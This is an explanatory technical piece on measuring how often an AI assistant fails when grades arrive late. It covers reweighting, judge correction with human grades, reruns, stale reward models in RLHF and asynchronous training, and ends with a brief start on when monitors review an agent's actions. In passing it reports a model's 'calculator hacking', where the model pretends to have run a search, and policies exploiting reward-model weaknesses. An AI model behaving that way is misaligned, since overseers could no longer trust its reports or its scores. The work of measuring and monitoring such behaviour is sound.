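If the airline waits 90 days for outcomes, it may have replaced its assistant before they arrive. To make decisions in April, it needs to estimate how often the current assistant fails on current traffic. It can reweight the grades it already has, use a few hundred human grades to correct a judge model's grades of new outputs, or run the current assistant on stored requests and grade its answers. These methods remove different parts of the error in a late score.

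### Reweighting old grades

An importance weight is the factor by which an old output counts more or less in the average, according to how likely that output is now. If P_old(x) was the probability of output x when the system produced it, and P_new(x) is its probability today, then

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of w(x) × y(x)

Here n is the number of graded outputs, and y(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

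In the Easter example, questions about group bookings rise from a fifth of the total to half. An ordinary question therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a group-booking question gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Suppose the airline has 400 grades from before Easter.

| Kind of question | Graded | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 320 | 16 | 0.625 | 10 |
| Group | 80 | 32 | 2.5 | 80 |
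| All | 400 | 48 | | 90 |

Reweighting raises the failure rate from 12% to 22.5%, the rate the old assistant would have on the Easter traffic. The airline can calculate this without new grades, but the new assistant's true rate in that example was 17%. The old figure was five points too low, and the reweighted one is 5.5 points too high because it accounts for the change in traffic but not for the better model.

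Correcting for a change in the model as well requires the probability each version assigns to each graded answer, which customers often can't get. In the earlier refund example, "14 days" fell from 80% of answers to 50%, so its weight is again 0.625. The method also assumes the old grades are still right, so it doesn't correct for grader drift or changed facts.

A few large weights can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the old assistant quoted an invented fee in one answer out of 1,000, and the new one does so in one out of ten. Each such answer in the old sample then gets a weight of 100. A sample of 400 old outputs has a 67% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate misses the problem entirely. If the sample contains one, that single answer adds 25 points to the estimated failure rate. The true figure is 10 points, which the method reaches only on average over many samples.

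The effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), roughly measures this loss of precision. The 400 grades in the Easter example are equivalent to 256 equally weighted ones. The effective sample size is much smaller for whole answers, because each answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. At a KL divergence of 2 for the whole answer, as in the earlier 200-token example, 400 grades are equivalent to about seven if the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed.

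Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) capped them at 50 when analyzing logs from a health-coaching assistant. Its weights covered only the choice of tool and style at each turn, not the full text, so the cap affected at most 0.29% of cases. The paper still does not claim an unbiased estimate for long conversations. In the example of the invented fee, the same cap would cut the average estimate from ten points to five.

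Reweighting old grades doesn't help with behaviour that the old model never showed, because there are no grades to reweight. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) requires the old system to have had a known chance, above zero, of taking every action. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every answer some probability, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes when it uses such weights to train reward models. But an action with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in any realistic log. If a new agent has begun to delete customers' files and the old records contain no deletions, the reweighted estimate for deletions is zero.

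For most operators, then, reweighting is a way to correct for traffic, which takes only a count of each kind of request.

### Correcting a judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses current outputs, so it needs no probabilities from either model. A judge model grades a large number of outputs, and people grade a small random subset of them. The gap between the two on the subset corrects the judge's overall figure:

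corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate on subset − judge's rate on subset)

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 10,000 outputs from the new assistant as failures, and the airline's reviewers also grade 400 of them.

| | People: failure | People: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 25 | 7 |
| Judge: pass | 19 | 349 |

The judge missed 19 failures and raised seven false alarms, so it counted 12 too few in 400, or three points. The corrected failure rate is 11%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance, which here comes to

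0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000 + (26/400 − 0.03²) / 400 = 0.000168

The square root is 1.3 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points. The 400 human grades alone also give 11% (44 failures), but with a margin of about 3.1 points. Without the judge, the airline would need about 580 human grades to reach a margin of 2.5 points. Running the judge on another 10,000 outputs would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human grades.

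A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge and the reviewers had disagreed on 40 outputs instead of 26, with the same net difference of 12, the margin would be slightly wider than with the human grades alone. A tuned version of the method prevents this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate on subset + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. For the airline, the best value is about 0.7, which narrows the margin to 2.4 points.

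When the judge grades far more outputs than people do, the share of human grades saved is roughly the squared correlation between the two sets of grades, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Here the squared correlation is 0.40, so the 400 human grades give about the same precision as 650 would without the judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers a judge worthwhile if this value is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At 0.2, the airline's margin would shrink only from 3.1 points to 2.8. Arawjo's software does not report results based on fewer than 15 human grades. With so few, the airline's margin would be about 12 points in either direction.

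In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the tuned method on six sets of machine translations. They estimated the difference in quality between pairs of systems and checked the estimates against human scores for the full sets. With one language-model judge, 95% confidence intervals from the judge's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. But when the human sample was small, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives.

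The gain can also be close to zero. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the tuned method was only marginally more accurate than human grades alone, because the language model's preferences were only weakly related to people's.

The human grades must come from the version the airline wants to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when they don't. The paper compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. One correction used the airline's anchor-set formula, which divides by 1 − a − b, and took the judge's error rates from human grades of only one model.

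| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Anchor-set formula, one model's human grades | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Tuned correction, each model's own human grades | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The borrowed grades made the judge's mistake far worse because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones and did better with Qwen's. Fresh grades for each model put the correct model ahead but still exaggerated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates looked similar for both models, the borrowed grades still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9. An airline takes the same risk if it uses human grades of its February assistant to correct the judge's scores for the April one.

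The 400 outputs must also be a random subset, and the airline needs grades for all of them. If reviewers checked only the outputs that the judge had failed, they would find the false alarms but none of the missed failures, and would wrongly lower the judge's figure from 8% to 6.25%. If hard cases go to a specialist for three weeks, the airline has to wait for those grades or have the specialist grade this sample first. Because the correction moves the judge's figure toward the human grades, any drift in the reviewers' standard also affects the result.

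The published tests provide little evidence about delay itself. For instance, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tests a mixture of human and model grading but assumes a representative sample and a judge whose behaviour stays stable.

### Rerunning stored requests

The airline can also take requests from its log, put them to the current assistant and grade the new answers:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of y(new answer to stored request i)

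Rerunning old requests on the new assistant removes the model term of the error but leaves the traffic term. In the Easter example, rerunning requests from before the holiday would give 9.2%, the new assistant's failure rate on the old traffic. Weighting ordinary and group questions by their current shares would then give the correct rate, 17%. The weights stay small because they no longer have to account for a change of model.

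A rerun also lets both versions answer the same requests, so a comparison needs fewer graded outputs to reach the same precision. Gao and colleagues found that using different inputs for the two systems nearly always increased the variance of the estimated difference. When the estimates also used the judge's scores, the average increase ranged from 11% to 167% across their datasets.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5,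 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. The previous rate is a late score, so this suggests that an old score can be hard to improve on when little has changed. An operator usually doesn't know in advance how much has changed, and a rerun is one way to find out.

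The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rerun predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between that result and the real rate had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

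The airline would face the same difficulty. If a traveller asked on 2 March about a flight the next day, the airline would have to rerun the question with the timetable and booking data as they were that day, or the assistant will look up a flight that has already left.

Even a perfect setup can't show how the conversation would have gone with a different assistant. Suppose the old assistant wrongly told a traveller that her fare was refundable, and she asked how to claim. The new assistant would have told her at the start that it wasn't, and she would have asked about changing the date. The rerun tests whether the new assistant corrects the old one's mistake, which its own users won't need it to do, but not how it handles the question about the date. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this problem but misses faults that build up over several turns. Williams and colleagues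 regenerated only one reply per conversation, after early trials in which simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement.

Old requests can still be useful. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reran about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 on recent OpenAI models. The resulting misbehaviour rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest, probably because the old conversations contained little agent work.

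Rerunning an agent's tasks is also risky, because the new model could damage live systems during the test. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. They gave the simulator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell the real records from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of this material, the rate was 11.6%.

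Reruns often miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million reruns.

### Dividing a budget of human grades

Suppose the airline can pay for 400 human grades a month and introduces its next assistant gradually, starting with 10% of traffic. A random sample of all outputs would include about 40 from the new version. With a failure rate near 11%, the margin of error for that version would be almost ten percentage points either way. Grading 200 outputs from each version cuts this to about four points and widens the old version's margin only from 3.2 points to 4.3. Once the old version is out of service, the new one should get the whole budget, apart from the regular checks on anchors.

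Within a version, the airline can divide the grades among groups of outputs. The total is most precise when each group's quota depends on its size and on how much its grades vary, a rule called Neyman allocation:

grades for a group = total grades × (share × S) / (sum of share × S over all groups)

S is the standard deviation of the grades in the group, which for a failure rate f is √(f(1 − f)). With equal numbers of ordinary and group questions, and failure rates of 4% and 30%, the rule assigns 120 of 400 grades to ordinary questions and 280 to group questions. The margin of error is then 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for an even split. The gain is small even though this calculation uses the true failure rates, which the airline would have to guess.

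Assigning more human grades to outputs the judge is less certain about can increase error if the judge is wrongly confident about the others. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten groups by a judge's score and compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human grades among them. When quotas were based on the judge's own uncertainty, the change in mean squared error across 19 question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one case where error rose, the judge was nearly certain that the top group was correct, so the rule cut that group's quota from 25 grades to five, even though people had approved only 77% of its outputs.

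Liu and colleagues recommend starting with quotas proportional to group size and weighting each group's average human grade by the group's share of the outputs. On three sets of human preferences, sampling that ignored the judge's scores had 7% to 62% more squared error than this method. Once the scores had guided the sampling, even the best possible linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference removed only another 1% to 5%. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit of a judge without fitting λ. An operator with few human grades should use fewer groups. In one dataset, 100 grades had to cover 40 groups, and 30 of the groups got only two each.

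Risk is another reason to use unequal quotas. If 100 of the month's 10,000 outputs authorise a payment, a random sample of 400 will include about four of them. The airline may prefer to grade all 100 and use the other 300 grades on the remaining outputs. Suppose 20 of the payments and 30 of the other outputs fail. The raw failure rate of 12.5% is too high because payments are a quarter of the sample but only 1% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives the correct overall rate, 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.1%. The airline should report the 20% separately, since a wrong payment may cost far more than a wrong answer.

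Some of the budget, perhaps a quarter, should always go to outputs drawn at random from everything the current system produces, regardless of the judge's score or the risk category. This random sample can reveal failures that nobody expected, which the other quotas are not designed to catch. But a kind of failure that never appears in 100 random outputs could still affect up to 3% of traffic (at 95% confidence), and that limit is too high to be reassuring for an agent that deletes files.

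Reviewers who find a cluster of bad answers will want to grade more like them. This helps them understand the fault, but counting the extra grades as ordinary ones biases the overall rate. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that combines judges with human grades assumes that earlier results don't influence which outputs people grade next. When Liu and colleagues used a first round of grades to set the quotas for a second and then pooled both rounds, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The airline should therefore set its quotas before the grades come in, log each output's chance of selection, and keep follow-up grades out of the monthly rate.

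## Training on grades given to an earlier version of the model

So far, the airline has used its grades to decide how far to trust its assistant. Developers also use grades to train the next version of a model. A late grade can do more lasting damage in training than in a report, because the error becomes part of the model.

The reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output, may have learned from outputs that the policy (the model in training) no longer produces. Its scores can then keep rising while people find the outputs no better, or worse. In other cases the score is correct, but the policy changes several times before learning from it. New human labels help when the reward model is outdated, but not when a correct score arrives too late.

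### Reward models that learned from old outputs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent learned from the reward model. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept comparing new clips of the agent's latest behavior.

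In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The comparisons came from a program that read the game's true score, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model had learned only part of what matters in the game because the early clips showed only early play. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, with about half as many requests per step after twice as much training.

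Meta had the same problem with chatbots. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches. As the chatbot improved, its answers changed, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore had people compare answers from the latest version before each new round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for the next generation.

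*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the fall in a later Meta product that lets people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It tested four reward models, each trained on all the batches of comparisons up to a certain date, on four batches from late 2024. The table shows how often each model chose the reply that annotators preferred when they judged the last reply in an existing conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

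| Newest labels in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points of accuracy on a batch 25 days newer than its own, but little more over the next two months. On conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, which is no better than guessing. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy without lowering it on older batches.

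Meta kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant, so grader drift is an unlikely cause. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of a changed policy, since the users' conversations and the characters may also have changed. Separating these causes matters little to an operator, because new labels from current traffic reflect all of these changes.

The twelfth version of the chat model shows what can happen when training optimizes too heavily for such scores. Meta compares versions by their win rate, which is how often the reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old one's. Successful versions usually had a win rate of 50% to 65% on users' conversations. This one had 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal test conversations. In a seven-day trial with real users, the share of people who used the product barely changed, and engagement among active users fell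 by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases, and engagement is an imperfect measure of quality, as OpenAI's experience with flattery showed.

### Why more old data doesn't solve the problem

A reward model can stay wrong even if it learns from an unlimited number of correctly labelled old outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to limits on what the reward model can represent. No reward model can match human judgement on every possible answer, so training finds the version with the smallest average error on the answers in its data. More data of the same kind helps training find that version more precisely, but a different version would be best once the policy starts to give other answers.

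Consider a very simple reward model that can learn only one thing, which is whether longer answers are better. People prefer a medium answer to a short one 80% of the time, and they also prefer a medium answer to a long one 80% of the time. The old policy rarely wrote long answers, so 95% of the comparisons are between short and medium answers and 5% are between medium and long ones. The longer answer wins in

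0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

of them. The reward model learns that longer is better, and a million more comparisons from the old policy would give the same 77%. Training then makes the policy write longer answers. Soon 90% of its answer pairs are medium against long, where the longer one usually loses, but the reward model still favours it.

Importance weights, which count an old output more if the current policy is more likely to produce it, can repair this. The comparisons between short and medium answers now make up 10% of the total instead of 95%, so each gets a weight of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Those between medium and long answers get 0.90/0.05, or 18. With these weights, the longer answer wins in

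0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

of comparisons, and the retrained reward model favours shorter answers. This requires no new labels, but it depends on there being some long answers in the old data. The repair also costs precision. With 1,000 comparisons, 90% of the weight would rest on just 50 of them, and the effective sample size would be about 62.

For real language models, the weight of a comparison is the product of two ratios, one for each answer:

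w = [P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)] × [P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected)]

In theory, the reward model should be retrained with new weights after every policy update, but that would take far too much computing. The method, called OCRM, approximates this by retraining in rounds. Developers first train a reward model in the usual way and use it to train the policy on about 100,000 sampled answers. They then calculate a weight for every old comparison, train a new reward model with those weights, and continue training the policy with it. They also change the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model is most reliable. After a correction, the reward model should be most reliable near the latest policy, so they measure the penalty from there.

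### What reweighting achieved

The researchers tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, both to label the training comparisons and, at the end, to measure how often the trained policy's answer beat a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
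| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large on summaries but small on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and was also the final judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

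Reweighting accounts for only part of this improvement. In a separate set of runs, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, achieving about two-thirds of the gain. The benefit of the weights, which would account for the remaining four points, is uncertain because each variant was run only once and repeated runs in the main experiment had standard deviations of two or three points.

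The researchers also made the weights very weak. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns 18 into about 1.003 and a trillion into about 1.03. Larger powers, up to 0.03, did no better. They used the weights at full strength only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible result. The argument for why old labels mislead is therefore better supported than this particular fix, though the full method clearly beat standard training in these tests.

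### Fresh labels, or training both models together

Fresh labels address the fault most directly, because people judge the policy's current answers. Old labels can still be useful. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons it had at the time. It used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

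Meta had found earlier that dropping old material can also harm the policy. Up to the third version of Llama 2's chat model, each round of one training method used only the best answers from the previous version. The third version became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added back the best answers from all earlier versions, and *Llama 2* reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

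Fresh labels take people's time to produce, and if they take six weeks to arrive, the policy may have changed again by then. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to update the reward model without new human labels. First, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy learns from the ranking. Then the old and new versions of the policy each answer another set of prompts. The method assumes that the new version's answer is better and trains the reward model on these pairs.

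The assumption is risky because the policy's improvement was measured only by the reward model that is now being corrected. If the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in that model, such as a tendency to score confident wrong answers highly, its new answers are worse, and the training teaches the reward model to score them even higher. To limit this, Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the old reward model scores the earlier answer much higher, and they stop if no saved version of the new policy wins at least 60% of comparisons with its predecessor. But both checks use the old reward model, so neither can detect a weakness that doesn't show in that model's scores.

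The assumption held up well in their experiments, which started from Llama 3 8B and used GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat ability, the joint method raised the length-adjusted win rate from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used all the prompts to train the policy, while the joint method used a third of them for the reward model. The updated reward model's average score on a standard test rose from 84.7 to 87.0, but nearly all of the gain was in reasoning, and its chat and safety scores hardly changed.

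Old data mattered here as well, and the best results came from mixing the new pairs with comparisons from the first round. Leaving out the first-round data made the reward model slightly worse. When the reward model was trained on first-round data alone, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.3 points lower than with the mixture. Shi and colleagues warn that the policy may start to exploit the reward model if the rounds continue indefinitely.

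| Approach | New human labels | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels each round | Yes | Annotators who can keep up with new versions | The policy moves again before the labels arrive |
| Reweighting old labels | No | Both versions' probabilities for every labelled answer | The old data contains too few answers like the new ones |
| Training both models together | No | Updates that really do improve the answers | The reward model learns to approve of its own mistakes |

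A developer can combine these methods, for example by using one of the two cheaper ones between batches of human labels. The next batch then provides the independent check that the cheaper methods lack.

### Correct scores that arrive after the policy has moved

In reinforcement learning, a score can also be out of date within minutes. Synchronous training, the simplest procedure, avoids this because the model learns from each batch of answers before generating the next, so every answer comes from the version that learns from it. But the chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model have to take turns, so each group sits idle while the other works, and one very long answer can hold up the whole batch.

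In asynchronous training, one group of chips trains on the last batch while the other writes the next one, using a slightly old copy of the policy. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B both synchronously and asynchronously, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. Some of their other runs also benefited from faster software for writing answers, but both versions used it here, so the saving came from doing the two jobs in parallel.

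Accurate scores can still mislead training if the policy has changed since it wrote the answers. When a program checks arithmetic answers against a key, a correct answer stays correct however long the policy takes to learn from it. But reinforcement learning depends on how much better an answer is than what the policy usually produces, and that difference shrinks as the policy improves. Suppose the policy solved a problem in 20% of its attempts when it wrote a batch, and solves it in 80% by the time it learns from the batch. A correct answer scores 100%, which is 80 percentage points above the old average but only 20 above the current one. Without a correction, the old batch pushes the policy four times as hard toward that answer as a new batch would.

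Developers measure this staleness in updates. If the policy writes N small batches and then trains on them one after another, the first batch is up to date and the last is N − 1 updates old. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied N from 1 to 64 when training models to summarise Reddit posts. Every run had 256 updates, so at N = 64 the policy wrote new answers only four times.

With PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, results were best at N = 1, almost as good at N = 2, and steadily worse beyond that. Quality fell roughly with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N lowered it by about the same amount. However, the stale runs showed the same trade-off as the fresh ones between summary quality and distance from the starting model, and had only progressed less far along it. At least in this test, staleness slowed learning without making that trade-off worse.

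Algorithms differed in how much staleness they tolerated. PPO was the best of those tested on fresh data but lost much of its advantage as N grew, as did RLOO, a simpler relative. Online DPO was the most tolerant and the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. In online DPO, the policy writes two answers, the reward model picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Writing two answers doesn't explain the result by itself, because a method that also wrote two but only imitated the better one tolerated staleness poorly. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between a good and a bad answer explains online DPO's tolerance.

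Larger policies were also less affected by stale data. With a policy of 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), online DPO did clearly worse at N = 16 and N = 32, but with 2.8 billion parameters it came close to the best result even at N = 64. Using a larger reward model did not make training less sensitive to stale data.

A lag of one update did no measurable harm in their full-scale tests. The Llama chatbot's answers beat human-written ones 57.2% of the time after either synchronous or asynchronous training, according to GPT-4o. On a set of school mathematics problems, a smaller model solved 52.6% after asynchronous training, which took 129 minutes, and 52.2% after synchronous training, which took 218 minutes. For most developers, then, the time saved justifies a moderate lag, though it is harder to know how much lag is moderate.

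### Lag multiplied by learning rate

The answer depends on both the number of updates and their size, which the learning rate, η, controls. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two combine in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this method, the policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

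The reasoning takes two steps. Let k be the number of updates since the policy wrote an answer, and let U be the most that one update can change the policy per unit of learning rate. After k updates, the policy has moved by at most k × η × U. If the direction of training changes smoothly as the policy moves, by at most C for each unit of distance, then

bias in one update ≤ C × U × k × η

The bias is the difference between the average update from old answers and the average update fresh answers would give. The formula gives an upper limit, but the real bias can be much smaller, for instance if some of the k updates cancel each other out.

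Suppose that after every S updates, the developer copies the latest policy to the chips that generate answers. The lag k then climbs from 0 to S − 1 and drops back to 0, and the limit on the bias rises and falls with it. With S = 16 and a learning rate η of 2 × 10⁻⁷, the largest value of k × η is 15 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ = 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. Copying after every eight updates reduces it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and keeping S at 16 but halving the learning rate reduces it about as much, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

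Experiments on mathematics problems supported this. Song and colleagues trained two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and recorded when the reward suddenly collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

| Updates between copies (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Stable |
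| 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 320 |

The run with S = 16 and η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ collapsed after 160 updates, and both changes in the example made it stable. In the table, S × η is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for every stable run and at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for every run that collapsed.

In each column, every collapse came at the same update, whatever the lag. Lag helped determine whether a run failed, but the timing depended on the learning rate. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ delayed the failure from update 32 to update 320. Only a further cut, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, kept the run stable for about 1,400 updates. Some failed runs had at first improved on both training and test problems, so a developer who stopped watching after 200 updates could have judged an unstable setting safe. A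 measure of how closely successive updates point in the same direction gave little warning near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, because it rose only just before the collapse.

These thresholds are specific to the setup. Most settings had a single run, and the times are only as precise as the interval between copies. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the collapses at S = 16 came after twice as many updates as with the Llama models. Developers should run a few short trials to find their own threshold and then test the chosen setting for as long as they intend to train.

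### Limiting the harm from old data

The most direct remedy is to cap the lag. Noukhovitch and colleagues capped it at one update, the lowest cap that still allows parallel work. Under a cap of four, the answer in the earlier example that was ten updates old when it entered training would be discarded. Long answers are the most likely to be discarded because they take the longest to write, so the policy may get too little practice on problems that need them. The developer can instead make training wait for slow answers, but this loses some of the time saved by working in parallel.

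A lower learning rate keeps all the answers but makes each update smaller. Halving it to allow twice the lag may roughly double the number of updates the policy needs to learn the same amount. Asynchronous training then saves time only if the extra updates take less time than waiting for fresh answers would have.

Importance weights can also correct for lag, and PPO and GRPO both calculate one for each token. Both algorithms clip these weights, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, to prevent extreme weights from causing huge updates. Suppose a token in a good answer had a probability of 10% and now has 15%. Its weight is 1.5, which is above the upper limit, so training on the old answer no longer raises the probability. If the probability had fallen to 5%, training on the answer would still raise it, because clipping only blocks updates that would move the probability further in the direction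 it has already moved. Meta's chat team adds another weight to correct for differences between the copy of the policy that writes answers and the copy being trained.

Clipping alone is not enough. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the GRPO runs that collapsed already had clipped weights but no additional correction for lag.

Developers can also gradually reduce the share of old data. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot-control system that won the simulation round of a clothes-folding competition against 61 other teams. It was trained partly on recordings of the robot's earlier attempts. The share of each set of recordings shrank by 2% per training round, so it halved in about 34 rounds. Larchenko made an exception for some old successes with the hardest garments, since newer examples were scarce.

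Several times, he also went back to a version of the policy from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including attempts by later versions. In his experience, this reliably broke habits that the policy had got stuck in during continuous training. But he built the system under contest pressure and ran few controlled comparisons, so nobody can tell how much either technique contributed to the win.

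A live test at Meta provides stronger evidence for using fresh data. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same chat model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so only the conversations leading up to the replies differed in age. Among users who were active at all, engagement was 10.6% higher with the copy trained on recent conversations. A team that keeps training on old prompts can therefore lose much of the benefit of using new replies.

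When scores rise but users see no improvement, or when training becomes unstable, the developer should find out what is out of date before trying a remedy. The developer can have people compare 200 pairs of answers from the current policy, then check how often the reward model agrees with them. A fall in agreement from 73% to 57%, like the one at Meta, is well outside the margin of error of about seven points and means new labels are needed. If agreement is as high as before, a short synchronous run from the same starting point will show whether lag is the cause. If that run has the same problem, the cause is elsewhere in the training, and neither more labels nor a tighter cap is likely to help.

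## Choosing when monitors and people review an agent's work

Suppose the airline lets its assistant act on bookings as well as answer questions, making it an agent that can change seats, pay refunds and delete duplicate records. If it pays the wrong person, a grade the next day can help the airline improve the agent but may come too late to get the money back. The airline has to choose which actions to check before they happen and which to review later.

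### Four times to review

A monitor can check each action before it runs, review the work after each turn or after the whole session, or read a sample of sessions later. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and replying, which may be one action or hundreds.

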